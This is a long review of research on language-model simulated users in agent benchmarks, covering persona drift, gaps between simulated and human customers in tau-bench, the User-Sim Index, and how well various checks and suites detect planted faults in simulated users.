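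*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that better memory would not solve. A short description such as "a 30-year-old man" fits many people, and the language model playing the user fills in the rest from the conversation. It may play a serious athlete if a health coach talks about training in technical terms, or someone who rarely exercises if the coach speaks more generally. Two agents tested with the same user description can therefore face different simulated people.

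Lin and colleagues express this by comparing an experiment on people with a simulated one. Let L be the traits in the description, x a full set of traits, and Y the outcome, such as the user's satisfaction. The average outcome for agent a is:

with people: Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | L)

with a simulated user: Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | a, L)

The only difference is the a in the last term. People stay the same whichever agent they are randomly assigned to, but an agent's words can change who the simulated user seems to be. When this happens, the measured difference between two agents is the true difference plus a bias, which can be positive or negative.

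Suppose half of all users are patient and answer 90% of questions usefully, while the other half are in a hurry and answer 50% usefully. Two agents that ask equally well should each get useful answers 70% of the time. But if one agent's style leads the model simulating the user to play a patient person in 80% of runs, and the other's does so in 40%, the agents would get useful answers 82% and 66% of the time, a gap of 16 points despite asking equally well.

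Some change in behaviour is legitimate, since people also talk differently to different agents. To detect the other kind, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about things that no conversation could change, such as its race or citizenship. They compare the answers z given after talking to each agent:

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |P(z | agent 1, L) − P(z | agent 2, L)|

If the user in the archive task claims to be an accountant in 70% of runs with one agent and 40% with the other, and an office assistant in the rest, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3. Chance alone will usually produce a value above zero. A low value doesn't prove safety, because the question may concern a trait unrelated to the outcome.

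To fix this, the researchers add the missing traits to the description. They ask the simulated user about a trait after conversations with each agent, pick one of the answers at random, and give it to the users of both agents. They repeat this with more traits until the distance is small enough.

Lin and colleagues tried this with six language models as simulated users, in an opinion survey and in conversations about books and films. Most models drifted at first. Adding traits consistently reduced the drift in the survey, but in the conversations it helped some models and hardly affected others. General traits like income and education sometimes made the drift worse, while answers to questions about the topic usually reduced it. The measured difference between conditions also shifted over the first few rounds and then settled, but without human data nobody can tell whether the final value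 is correct.

In the conversations, one agent praised a book or film and the other criticised it, a much bigger contrast than most agents in a clarification test would show. A clarification test also gives the simulated user its hidden facts in writing, so the agent's style shouldn't change which quarter the user names. Drift is more likely to affect what the instructions leave open, such as how patient the user is or which preferences it makes up. Stored answers, like those in HiL-Bench, can't drift.

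### Contradictions on purpose

Real people forget things, misspeak and change their minds, so a perfectly consistent simulated user can make a test too easy. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) found that the user was the main cause of 21% of failed customer-service conversations when people played the customer, and of 35% when a small Llama model did so without special instructions.

A designer can include such behaviour and still know the correct answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, wrote four versions of 414 tasks. In one version, the user suggests a change and then rejects it, and in another the user accepts the same change. A third has no interruption, and the fourth has a harmless clarification. The correct answer is different only in the version where the user accepts the change, so the user is not at fault if a model gets confused.

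Across eight models, average accuracy was 55.4% without an interruption, 51.0% with the harmless clarification, 49.9% when the user accepted the change and 47.4% when the user rejected it. Part of the drop therefore comes from the extra conversation alone. When models received everything in one message, they solved 90.9% of the changed tasks, compared with 91.7% of the originals, so the changed tasks weren't noticeably harder.

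Other tests also plan difficult behaviour in advance. *TurnFlow* (2026) has simulated users expand their requests in stages, and *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) searches for behaviour that makes an agent's work harder without changing the user's goal. The contradictory user in ClarifyMT-Bench is also planned, and the correct response is to ask again.

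A contradiction in what the simulated user says can be a fair test or a flaw, depending on whether the designer planned it. Suppose the user in the archive task first says "the third quarter" and later mentions "the second-quarter reports". If the designer planned this, every agent encounters the contradiction, and an agent that asks which quarter is right is told "The third, sorry". The contradiction is then a fifth blocker, and an agent that ignores it should lose points. If it was an accident, only some agents encounter it, and the user may answer the same question with "the second". The agent then moves the wrong reports because it asked, while a less careful agent that kept to the first answer passes.

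## How closely simulated users resemble real ones

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike the people it represents. Two groups of researchers had people play the customer in tau-bench, keeping the tasks and the agent the same, and both found large differences between real and simulated users. Many of these differences are in tone, such as how often the customer says "please", and may not affect how many questions the agent asks.

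### Two studies with people as customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares human and simulated customers on all 165 retail and airline tasks. Three people attempted each task, and 451 adults in the United States took part in the resulting 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people, and did better, reaching up to 77.8%, when most of the general-purpose models played the customer. The researchers conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode", because they cooperate, rarely get annoyed and give a lot of information at once. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed only those, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it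 was, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks but a more varied group of people. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries. The last column shows the gap between the agent's success rate with people and its success rate with the simulated customer, averaged over the six difficulty levels.

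| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The dialect gap was much wider among Americans aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. The agent's success on all the retail tasks also varied by up to 9 points depending on which of four models played the customer.

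The simulated customer made some moderate tasks look too easy. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, American participants succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The simulated customer also made the hardest tasks look too hard, though part of that gap comes from selecting tasks that failed five times in a row. This selection can't explain the drop at the 60% level, because 60% is close to the average for all retail tasks. It also can't explain the dialect gap, since both groups faced the same tasks.

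The "easy mode" may come partly from language models following a written brief more exactly than people do, so lower success with people doesn't necessarily mean that people are harder to serve. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated customer. They judged the customer alone to be at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people, but in 40.0% of those with the simulated customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program counted as failures. A participant who overlooks a condition in the script may leave satisfied even though the database doesn't match the one correct end state.

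### What the User-Sim Index measures

The same researchers combined their comparisons into the User-Sim Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulated user resembles people. Four of its six parts describe the user's messages. For each feature of the messages, the index compares the simulated user's average, M, with the human average, H:

feature score = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) ÷ (M + H)

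GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its turns, with phrases like "I think" or "maybe", while people hedged in 7.3% of theirs. Its hedging score is 100 × 2 × 7.3 ÷ 21.9, or 67. The six parts count equally, as do the features within each part.

The table shows the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, and two others. The human column gives the agreement between separate groups of participants.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5-mini | UserLM-8B |
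|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, dashes, variety | 87.4 | 45.1 | 39.4 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | Length of the opening, identifiers per turn, share of words in the first two turns | 97.9 | 86.6 | 74.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | The user's own hedging, certainty, pushback and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | Emotion, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 68.7 | 80.0 |
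| Ratings | The user's survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.5 | 67.4 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success at each level of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 86.0 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six parts | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 |

The part called "clarification" counts how often the user hedges, sounds certain, objects, or asks the agent something. It does not count the agent's questions or check whether the user answers them properly. GPT-5-mini's 83.1 is close to the human 88.0, but this doesn't show that an agent would ask GPT-5-mini about as many questions as it would ask a person.

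The overall index is also a poor guide to whether a simulated user is suitable for a clarification test. DeepSeek-V3.1 is 16.7 points below people, and communication style and survey ratings account for about two-thirds of that gap. Matching people's style would raise its index from 76.0 to 83.1, even if it still revealed the same facts at the same moments. On the information pattern, the part most relevant to clarification, DeepSeek-V3.1 is only 11 points below people.

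The index can fall even when relevant behaviour improves. In one experiment, researchers used a more realistic prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, ask questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, but the share of its words in the first two turns also fell, from 43% to 38%, which is closer to the 32% for people. Its hedging moved further from human behaviour, rising from 7% of turns to 13%, compared with 6% for people.

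About 5.8 of the 6.3 points lost came from error reactions and outcomes. Small changes in rare behaviour have a large effect on this score. GPT-5-mini expressed emotion in 1.3% of its turns with the usual prompt, the same rate as people, and in 0.7% with the new one. That difference of about one turn in 170 cuts the score for that feature from 100 to 70. For a clarification test, the new prompt may have helped by slowing disclosure but hurt by adding hedging, which can prompt extra questions.

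### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

A more capable model is not automatically a better simulated user. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on the index, below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. Naous and colleagues had already found that better assistants don't make better simulated users, and trained a model, UserLM-8B, on real conversations to write the user's side. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that UserLM-8B did poorly in tau-bench. It gave 4.8 identifiers per turn, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

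The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people. The researchers attribute this to the model's trouble following complicated instructions. Real conversations can teach a model how people write, but a tau-bench customer must also keep track of a specific order, address and set of conditions. Three other models fine-tuned for role-play or human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and none of the four came close to people.

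Simulated users can also be built from recorded conversations. According to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, RealUserSim uses 600 real conversations between 460 people and AI assistants, each paired with a description of the person's problem. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) goes further by extracting from a recorded coding session what the developer wanted, what made them accept or reject work, and what triggered each request. If the real developer complained that an agent had saved a change too early, the simulated one complains only if the new agent does the same.

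Kim and colleagues tested how closely simulated developers resemble real ones in 89 sessions. They gave the simulated developer the real conversation up to a certain point and had it write the next reply. A language model rated the similarity to the real reply at 53.2 out of 100. A simulated user that knew the developer's goals but not what had triggered each request scored 26.3. Even a good simulation can't be expected to score 100, since a person might not write the same reply twice. Sixteen developers also read simulated versions of themselves and marked 49% of the replies as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me".

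The simulated developer sounded realistic but did not always ask for the right things at the right time. In 33% of replays with new agents, it requested something earlier than the real developer had, and in 52% it requested work that the real one never wanted. If a new agent asks about something that never came up in the original session, the recording also provides no evidence of how the real developer would have answered.

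*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* leaves the model and the task unchanged and adds instructions for how the simulated user should communicate. A search program repeatedly rewrites the code that generates these instructions and keeps the versions whose conversations look most human. A classifier scores how human the conversations look from 19 features of the simulated user's messages, and a second score rewards variety. On retail tasks, the average of the four behaviour scores rose from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. Human judges took the resulting users for real people 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for actual people and 46.5% for the standard simulated user.

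The results were less convincing on the RealUserSim conversations. The classifier gave the new users an average probability of 0.990 of being human, compared with 0.989 for real people. But their scores fell from 62.9 to 56.4 for information pattern and from 36.7 to 35.2 for the user's own clarification behaviour. A simulated user can therefore become almost indistinguishable from people to a classifier while releasing information less realistically than before.

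The researchers also trained an agent partly on conversations with these users and had 36 people talk to it. It completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained only with the standard simulated user. With only 239 conversations, this 7-point gap could easily be chance. The agent made fewer tool calls per conversation (5.0 instead of 7.9) and took more turns (15.2 instead of 13.5). It might have been asking more questions before acting, but the study doesn't report how many it asked. The interface gave participants the facts of their task piece by piece so that they wouldn't reveal everything at once, which encouraged the same gradual disclosure that the agent had practised with.

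*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) bases its simulated developers on 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. Each message describes a problem clearly ("Exported dates are one day early") or vaguely ("The export looks off"), and offers either no explanation of the cause or one that is correct, off-target or wrong. These combinations make eight personas, and the simulated user switches between them as often as developers did in the recorded sessions. Only 19% of the sessions that changed code opened with a clear description of the problem and a correct explanation, although many tests assume such a user throughout.

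Wu and colleagues tested four agents with both the changing personas and a user who was always clear and correct. Three scored lower with the personas, by 0.020 to 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Kimi-K3 scored 0.042 higher. But the recorded sessions determine only how the simulated user expresses itself. A fixed rule makes it give a direct answer to any direct question. It also offers guidance after every turn in which the bug remains, so an agent that never asks still gets more information.

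UserSWE also penalizes asking. A turn without a code change counts as half a turn, and a task with a limit of five turns earns (6 − turns used) ÷ 5. An agent that asks one question and then fixes the bug uses 1.5 turns and scores 0.9. An agent that guesses scores 1.0 if it is right, and 0.8 if it is wrong but succeeds on the next turn. Under these assumptions, asking gives a higher expected score only if the guess has less than a 50% chance of being right. This threshold comes from the scoring formula, not from how developers feel about interruptions.

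### How real people answer clarifying questions

To copy how people reply to clarifying questions, all these methods need enough such replies to learn from, and coding sessions contain relatively few. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Developers pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its work had failed.

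The 3% is a rate per turn, so it isn't directly comparable with an ask rate. The sessions average about 13 prompts. If each turn had an independent 3% chance of containing a question, about a third of sessions that long would contain at least one. Questions probably cluster in some sessions, which would lower that share. The figures also describe only how often the agent asks. A developer's correction after a bad result differs from an answer to a question because the agent has already acted.

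*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), an older study of search systems, found that people looking for a product were willing to answer a certain number of relevant questions and stopped once they had found the product. About 17% of their answers were wrong. If that rate applied independently to each of the four questions in the archive task, all four answers would be correct only 47% of the time. Someone who wants to move their own reports may make fewer mistakes than someone shopping in an experiment, but a simulated user that always gives the right value is unrealistically reliable.

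People can also ignore a question. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes that web search users can skip a clarifying question and go straight to the results, and that they are more likely to engage with more specific questions. On question-and-answer sites like StackExchange, someone other than the original poster may answer a clarifying question, or nobody may. The simulated users in HiL-Bench, LHAW and VagueBench, by contrast, always reply.

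*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes an inattentive simulated user, which has a 20% chance of answering each question with something like "I don't remember exactly." An agent that asks four questions would get at least one such reply in 59% of runs. The 17% rate from product search can't confirm the 20% setting, because it measures wrong answers, which affect an agent differently. An agent can tell from "I don't remember" that it still lacks the fact, but a confident wrong answer gives it no reason to ask again.

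Answering an assistant's questions may also lead people to check its work less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as choosing an apartment or arranging a dinner. Half answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation directly. The researchers made two of every three recommendations violate a stated requirement. People who had answered questions spent less time checking and more often accepted the result unchanged, even when it contained an error. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered.

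The recommendations also reflected the preferences people had given in their answers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal result. Participants had to choose one of two prepared answers, so they couldn't skip a question or say they didn't know. The finding still matters for tests in which the user can correct the agent's mistakes, because a simulated user told to check every detail will catch errors that a person who felt understood might let through. Such a test could therefore overstate how good the final result is when the agent asks a question.

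### Which differences should change the agent's questions

A difference between simulated and real users should affect an agent's questions if it changes what the agent already knows, what a reply contains, or how willing the person seems to answer. Many of the measured differences do none of these. The table lists the largest or clearest differences and the probable effect of each.

| Difference | Simulated user | People | Likely effect on the agent's questions |
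|---|---|---|---|
| Turns containing a dash | 59% (GPT-5-mini) | 1.7% | None |
| Polite turns | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 15.3% | Small, unless the agent takes politeness for patience |
| Turns of three words or fewer | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 29.0% | None if the short reply answers the question, more follow-ups if it doesn't |
| Turns with hedging | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | 7.3% | More follow-ups if the hedge makes an answer uncertain |
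| Identifiers per turn | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) | 2.6 | Fewer questions if the agent needed those identifiers |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 43% (GPT-5-mini) | 32% | Fewer questions if the words contain hidden facts |

Seshadri and colleagues' data show that a simulated customer can differ greatly in style from people without much changing how much an agent asks. The simulated customer was polite in 39.2% of its turns, while people were polite in 19.9% of theirs. Assuming the agent took half of the turns, it asked something in about 4.2 turns per conversation with either. With the simulated customer, a slightly smaller share of the agent's turns contained a question, but the conversations were longer, at 16.2 turns against about 15. These counts include any kind of question, so the number of clarifying questions could still differ.

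Changing how a user releases information can have a much larger effect. Suppose an agent needs a name, a ZIP code and an order number, and requests all three in one message. If the customer supplies everything, the agent asks only once. Some of the instructions in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tell the user to answer only one requested field at a time, so the same agent has to ask three times. Another tells the user to leave order numbers out of the opening message, which can add a question to a conversation that would otherwise have had none and so raise the ask rate.

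Tone is harder to classify because it can affect what an agent believes about the user. A curt or irritated message might discourage questions, as the description of a busy executive did in the experiment by Pu and colleagues. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated customer to be less polite, the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. Much of this could be chance, because each task was run only five times. Even with the same prompt, two sets of five runs would produce different numbers of successes about 75% of the time for a task with a true success rate of 50%. A better test would be to rewrite the customer's messages in different tones without changing any facts, then count the agent's questions.

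In a task-first test, these differences can affect only what happens after the agent's first question, but in tau-bench an unrealistic opening can also change whether the agent asks at all.

### The people in these studies were also playing a role

Both tau-bench studies compare simulated customers with paid participants who had a script. The participants didn't own the air purifier or need the refund, and they could look up the required details on the same screen. Seshadri and colleagues told their participants not to make up information and gave them an opening line containing an email address, so their study can't show what customers would volunteer in a first message they wrote themselves.

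*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants played their role badly, for example by departing from the script or inventing facts. In a sample of 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, including 6 that one of the researchers had considered acceptable. This filter makes sense for comparing people and models on the same task, but it may remove the forgetful or mistaken answers that make real clarification difficult. The human score of 92.7 therefore measures how well groups of careful role-players agree with each other.

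The developers in SWE-chat's recorded sessions were doing their own work, so they weren't acting. But nobody wrote down what they knew before they started, so when a developer left a question unanswered, a researcher often can't tell whether they didn't know the answer, found it too much trouble to reply, or missed the question. In a scripted study, the researcher knows every hidden fact, but the participant has no real stake in the task. A study could combine real stakes with known facts by having people bring their own tasks and write down the relevant details before they start. Researchers could then compare each reply with those notes and count how often people answer correctly, make a mistake, say they don't know, or ignore the question.

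## What checks on a simulated user establish

Comparing a simulated user's replies with notes that real people wrote beforehand would be expensive, and most test designers use cheaper checks. In the weakest check, people judge whether individual replies look right. A stronger one tests whether the simulated user accepts the same answers a person would. The strongest compares simulated users' ratings of assistants with people's ratings of the same assistants.

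### Ratings of single replies

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find the best trip for a customer, such as the cheapest hotel and flight that meet every requirement. GPT-5 plays the customer, and a program updates GPT-5's instructions at each turn, including whether to reveal another requirement. Annotators from a professional service compared 198 of GPT-5's replies, drawn from 45 conversations, with the customer's script. They marked errors and scored each reply from 1 to 5 for clarity and for how well it fitted the conversation.

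The median was 4 on both scales. The annotators found that the simulated user invented a requirement or preference in 6.1% of replies, failed to reveal a requirement properly in 4.0%, and complained wrongly about a recommendation in 0.5%.

Such ratings can show that most replies are understandable and match the script, but they show less about whole conversations. With 4.4 rated replies per conversation, if 6.1% of replies contained an invented detail and the errors were independent, about 24% of conversations would contain at least one. The annotators could mark a customer who failed to reveal a requirement on cue, but they had no category for one who revealed it too early. They also did not rate the opening message, where early disclosure can distort an ask rate the most.

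A simulated user's reply can be clear, correct and natural and still change how much an agent asks. Zhou and colleagues describe a replay of a real session in which someone wanted a house-hunting app for Kenya. When the agent asked what platform to build it for, the simulated user said it should be a web app, then added the app's name, the programming tools and where to deploy it. The real user had mentioned the name and the deployment only in later messages. An annotator who saw only this reply would find little to criticise, but the agent no longer had any reason to ask about those points.

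The simulated user can also lower the ask rate by giving extra facts before the agent's first question. Suppose the agent in the archive task writes "I'll start by listing the folder", and the user replies, "Thanks. It's the third quarter, for the finance archive. Keep the signed copies and notify the auditor." If this happens in 30 of 100 runs, an agent that would otherwise always ask has an ask rate of 70%. Raters would accept each reply on its own, because the fault is in how often and how early such replies occur, and they can't judge that without real conversations for comparison.

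Qin and colleagues have some evidence that timing matters. Agents found one of the best trips less often when the customer took more turns to state every requirement. The researchers grouped the conversations afterwards, so part of this pattern may come from slower customers having more requirements.

### People replaying a conversation

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes a pilot study of the simulated user's decision to accept or correct an assistant's answer to an ambiguous question. For example, the question might be who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions, and the simulated user has access to which version is meant. Nine people from a university read logged conversations in the role of the person asking. They knew what that person had meant, and judged whether the last answer would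 have satisfied them.

The human verdict matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations, or 81%. A simulated user that accepted every answer would have matched in 83%, because people were satisfied in 74 of the 89. The simulated user's rejections are more informative, and people agreed with only 8 of the 18. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 66%.

The people were sometimes wrong too. In six of the disputed cases, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the person had meant. Eight people who judged the same ten conversations were unanimous on only six.

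The study counts corrections and questions together as clarification effort. A simulated user that rejects acceptable answers adds corrections, so the pilot gives some reason to think the measured effort is too high. However, the pilot did not test how the simulated user answers clarifying questions. The simulated user is instructed to answer in one sentence from its background information, or to reply "That is irrelevant" if the answer isn't there. Nobody asked the readers whether they would have said more or said it differently. Because the conversations had already taken place, the study also can't show what the assistant would have done after a different reply.

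### Agreement with people's ratings

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had 107 crowd workers hold 909 conversations with nine assistants. The workers either solved a mathematics problem with the assistant as tutor or wrote a document with its help, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o played the user on the same tasks and also rated the assistant in these simulated conversations. The researchers compared the workers' ratings with GPT-4o's across 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one difficulty level or document type.

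When GPT-4o simulated users from a basic prompt, the rank correlation between its ratings and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when it also received a profile of each person's habits, such as message length and how they gave feedback. In tutoring, the profile cut the simulated user's messages from an average of 90 words to 24, close to the human average of 16. Each simulated tutoring conversation cost $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

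This is a stronger check than whether the simulated user's messages are plausible, because the simulated user has to lead to the same verdict on the assistants. Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from the rater. When GPT-4o rated the human conversations, its ratings correlated with the people's own at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents.

Agreement is likely to be lower elsewhere. The researchers extracted each profile from the same human conversation they later used for comparison, and a new task has no such conversation. They also tried ten versions of the simulated user and used the same data to choose the best. For documents, people rated all the assistants similarly except two weak ones from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, so much of that correlation may come from those two.

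The ratings also measure satisfaction. Two assistants can get the same rating even if one asks twice as many questions, so high agreement does not show that a simulated user would produce the right ask rate.

### Planting faults to test the checks

Zhou and colleagues tested whether quality scores can be used to detect a bad simulated user. They ran replays of real work sessions in pairs, with the same agent in both. In the control replay, GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the user from a profile of the original person. In the other, the researchers added one of ten faults to the simulated user.

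They applied scores adapted from three published suites: SimulatorArena, VISTA (a toolkit for simulating users), and SWE-Together (a test of coding agents). They also built their own suite. The table shows which faults each published suite detected and, for each fault, one measure from the new suite that also detected it.

| Planted fault | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
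| Favours one agent and excuses its errors | No | No | No | Ranking agreement |
| Stays dissatisfied however well the agent works | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ranking agreement |
| Approves broken work | Yes | No | No | Mix of user actions |
| Stops after about half the original number of messages | No | No | Yes | Constraints |
| Gives every requirement in the first two messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mix of user actions |
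| Pursues a different goal | No | Yes | No | Intent |
| Forgets the user's firm requirements | No | No | Yes | Constraints |
| Writes in a different style | Yes | No | Yes | Persona |
| Switches language | Yes | Yes | No | Persona |
| Helps the agent debug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Persona |
| Faults detected | 6 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

To decide whether a measure had detected a fault, the researchers calculated:

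drop = average of (score of the control replay − score of the faulty replay)

A suite detects a fault if, on at least one of its measures, the 95% confidence interval for the drop lies entirely above zero. For measures that describe a whole group of users rather than one conversation, the researchers drew 200 samples of 100 sessions each and required the 2.5th percentile of the drops to be above zero.

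This rule favours suites with many measures, because a measure that cannot detect a fault still has about a 2.5% chance of passing. The chance of at least one false detection is 7% with three independent measures, as in VISTA, and 18% with eight, the number of main measures in the new suite.

The rule also hides how close some results were. Favouritism lowered the new suite's ranking agreement by 0.04 and the SimulatorArena rating's agreement by 0.03, but only the SimulatorArena interval reached zero. A separate test gives better evidence of a difference. It compared groups in which all the favoured agent's replays were faulty with groups that had no faults. Ranking agreement scored the fault-free group higher about 99% of the time, while the best published measure did so 64% of the time.

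Between them, the three published suites detected every fault except favouritism. A designer could therefore cover most of these faults by combining existing measures.

The fault closest to premature disclosure is giving every requirement in the first two messages. All four suites detected it, but only by averaging over many conversations. The best published measure scored the control higher with a win rate of 0.58 on individual pairs of replays, only slightly better than chance, and 0.99 on groups of 100 sessions. People who tried to pick the faulty replay from a pair were right 50% of the time for this fault and 56% of the time across all ten faults. Even the User-Sim Index, which includes measures of disclosure, scored the sound groups higher only about 60% of the time.

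Early disclosure can improve a score. One part of the new suite's persona measure checks whether the simulated user keeps to the original person's goal, and this score was higher on average when the user gave all the requirements at the start, possibly because doing so left no doubt about what the user wanted. To detect premature disclosure, designers should therefore compare when users disclose information across many simulated and real conversations, rather than read a few transcripts.

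### Ranking, population and individual

The new suite has three levels. Ranking agreement measures whether the simulated user puts agents in the same order as real users do. A language model labels each of the user's reactions, and each agent receives a score:

satisfaction = (acceptances + endings − corrections − rejections) ÷ all labelled reactions, including endings

If an agent's users accept its work five times, correct it three times, reject it once, and end two sessions, its satisfaction is (5 + 2 − 3 − 1) ÷ 11, or 0.27. Ending a session counts in the agent's favour, although real users may also leave because they have given up.

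In the main comparison, the reference ranking of agents comes from real users, with about 1,000 sessions for each agent. Anyone with that much data on an agent hardly needs a simulated user to rank it. The check is more useful for choosing a simulated user based on known agents, which can then be used to rank new ones, assuming its accuracy carries over.

Population behaviour is about whether simulated users as a group act like real ones. The suite compares the mix of actions, such as reporting a bug or adding a task, along with features of the messages and how users react after an agent's error. It also compares the share of key information that comes from the user, u:

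odds ratio = [u(simulated) ÷ (1 − u(simulated))] ÷ [u(real) ÷ (1 − u(real))]

score = 100 × the smaller of the odds ratio and 1 ÷ the odds ratio

If real users supply 40% of the key information and simulated users supply 60%, the odds ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.67, or 2.25, and the score is 44. This is the measure closest to clarification, but it doesn't distinguish information the user volunteered from information the agent asked for.

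Individual fidelity means that each replay keeps the original person's goal, firm requirements, and way of communicating and judging work. In one session, the real user wanted to start a YouTube channel and chose alternate history as its subject. The simulated user, which had no planted fault, chose internet mysteries and requested a name and logo to match. VISTA and SWE-Together gave the simulated user full marks for keeping to the goal, but the new suite recorded a major departure.

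A population score is not enough to catch faults such as early stopping. Cutting the replays short raised the average population score by 7.7 points, and the sound group did not outscore the shortened group in any of the 200 draws. The simulated users normally wrote more messages than real people, so stopping early made their sessions look more realistic even though they left before the work was finished. The individual measures detected the fault because the shortened replays dropped goals and requirements more often.

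Zhou and colleagues designed both the faults and the suite that detected all ten of them, so the perfect score calls for some caution. Several of the suite's measures closely match a planted fault. For example, one fault removes the user's requirements, and one measure checks whether the user kept them. The published suites, by contrast, were made for other purposes. A fairer test would use faults invented by people who had not seen any of the suites.

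Detecting a fault on average is also much easier than identifying which conversations are faulty. Persona was the new suite's best measure for separating faulty replays from sound ones. With a cut-off that accepted 5% of the faulty replays, it accepted only 10% of the sound ones.

### Six simulated users on the same sessions

Zhou and colleagues then applied the suite to six simulated users on 351 real sessions. Each of the three levels has a score from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these scores.

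| Simulated user | Ranking agreement | Population behaviour | Individual fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

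None of the simulated users led on all three levels. The Terra user's messages contained code about 3.5 times as often as real users' messages did, which helps explain its low population score. The first two differ by only one point overall but have quite different strengths.

The researchers designed the three profile-based users themselves. The profiles draw on the original conversation and the finished work, so these users start with information about what the person eventually wanted. That should help them stay faithful to the person, but they could also reveal later requirements too soon.

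No measure in the suite counts the agent's clarifying questions, so a simulated user can score well and still change how often the agent asks them. Researchers could test for this directly by also counting the agent's questions in the paired replays.

### Estimating what a question is worth without answering it

*AM-Bench* avoids the problem of making replies realistic by not replying to the agent. Each of its tasks has a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. For example, a complete task might ask for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal would ask for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal would name the file without asking for a particular result. *AM-Bench* tested five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total.

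If the agent asks a question, nobody answers. The researchers estimate what an answer would have been worth from the same model's runs on the complete task in the same harness:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the success rate on the complete version. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of three runs on the complete archive task, so F is 67%. On the short version, it fails all three runs but asks a question in one. That run counts as 67% instead of 0, so the estimated success rate is 67% ÷ 3, or 22%.

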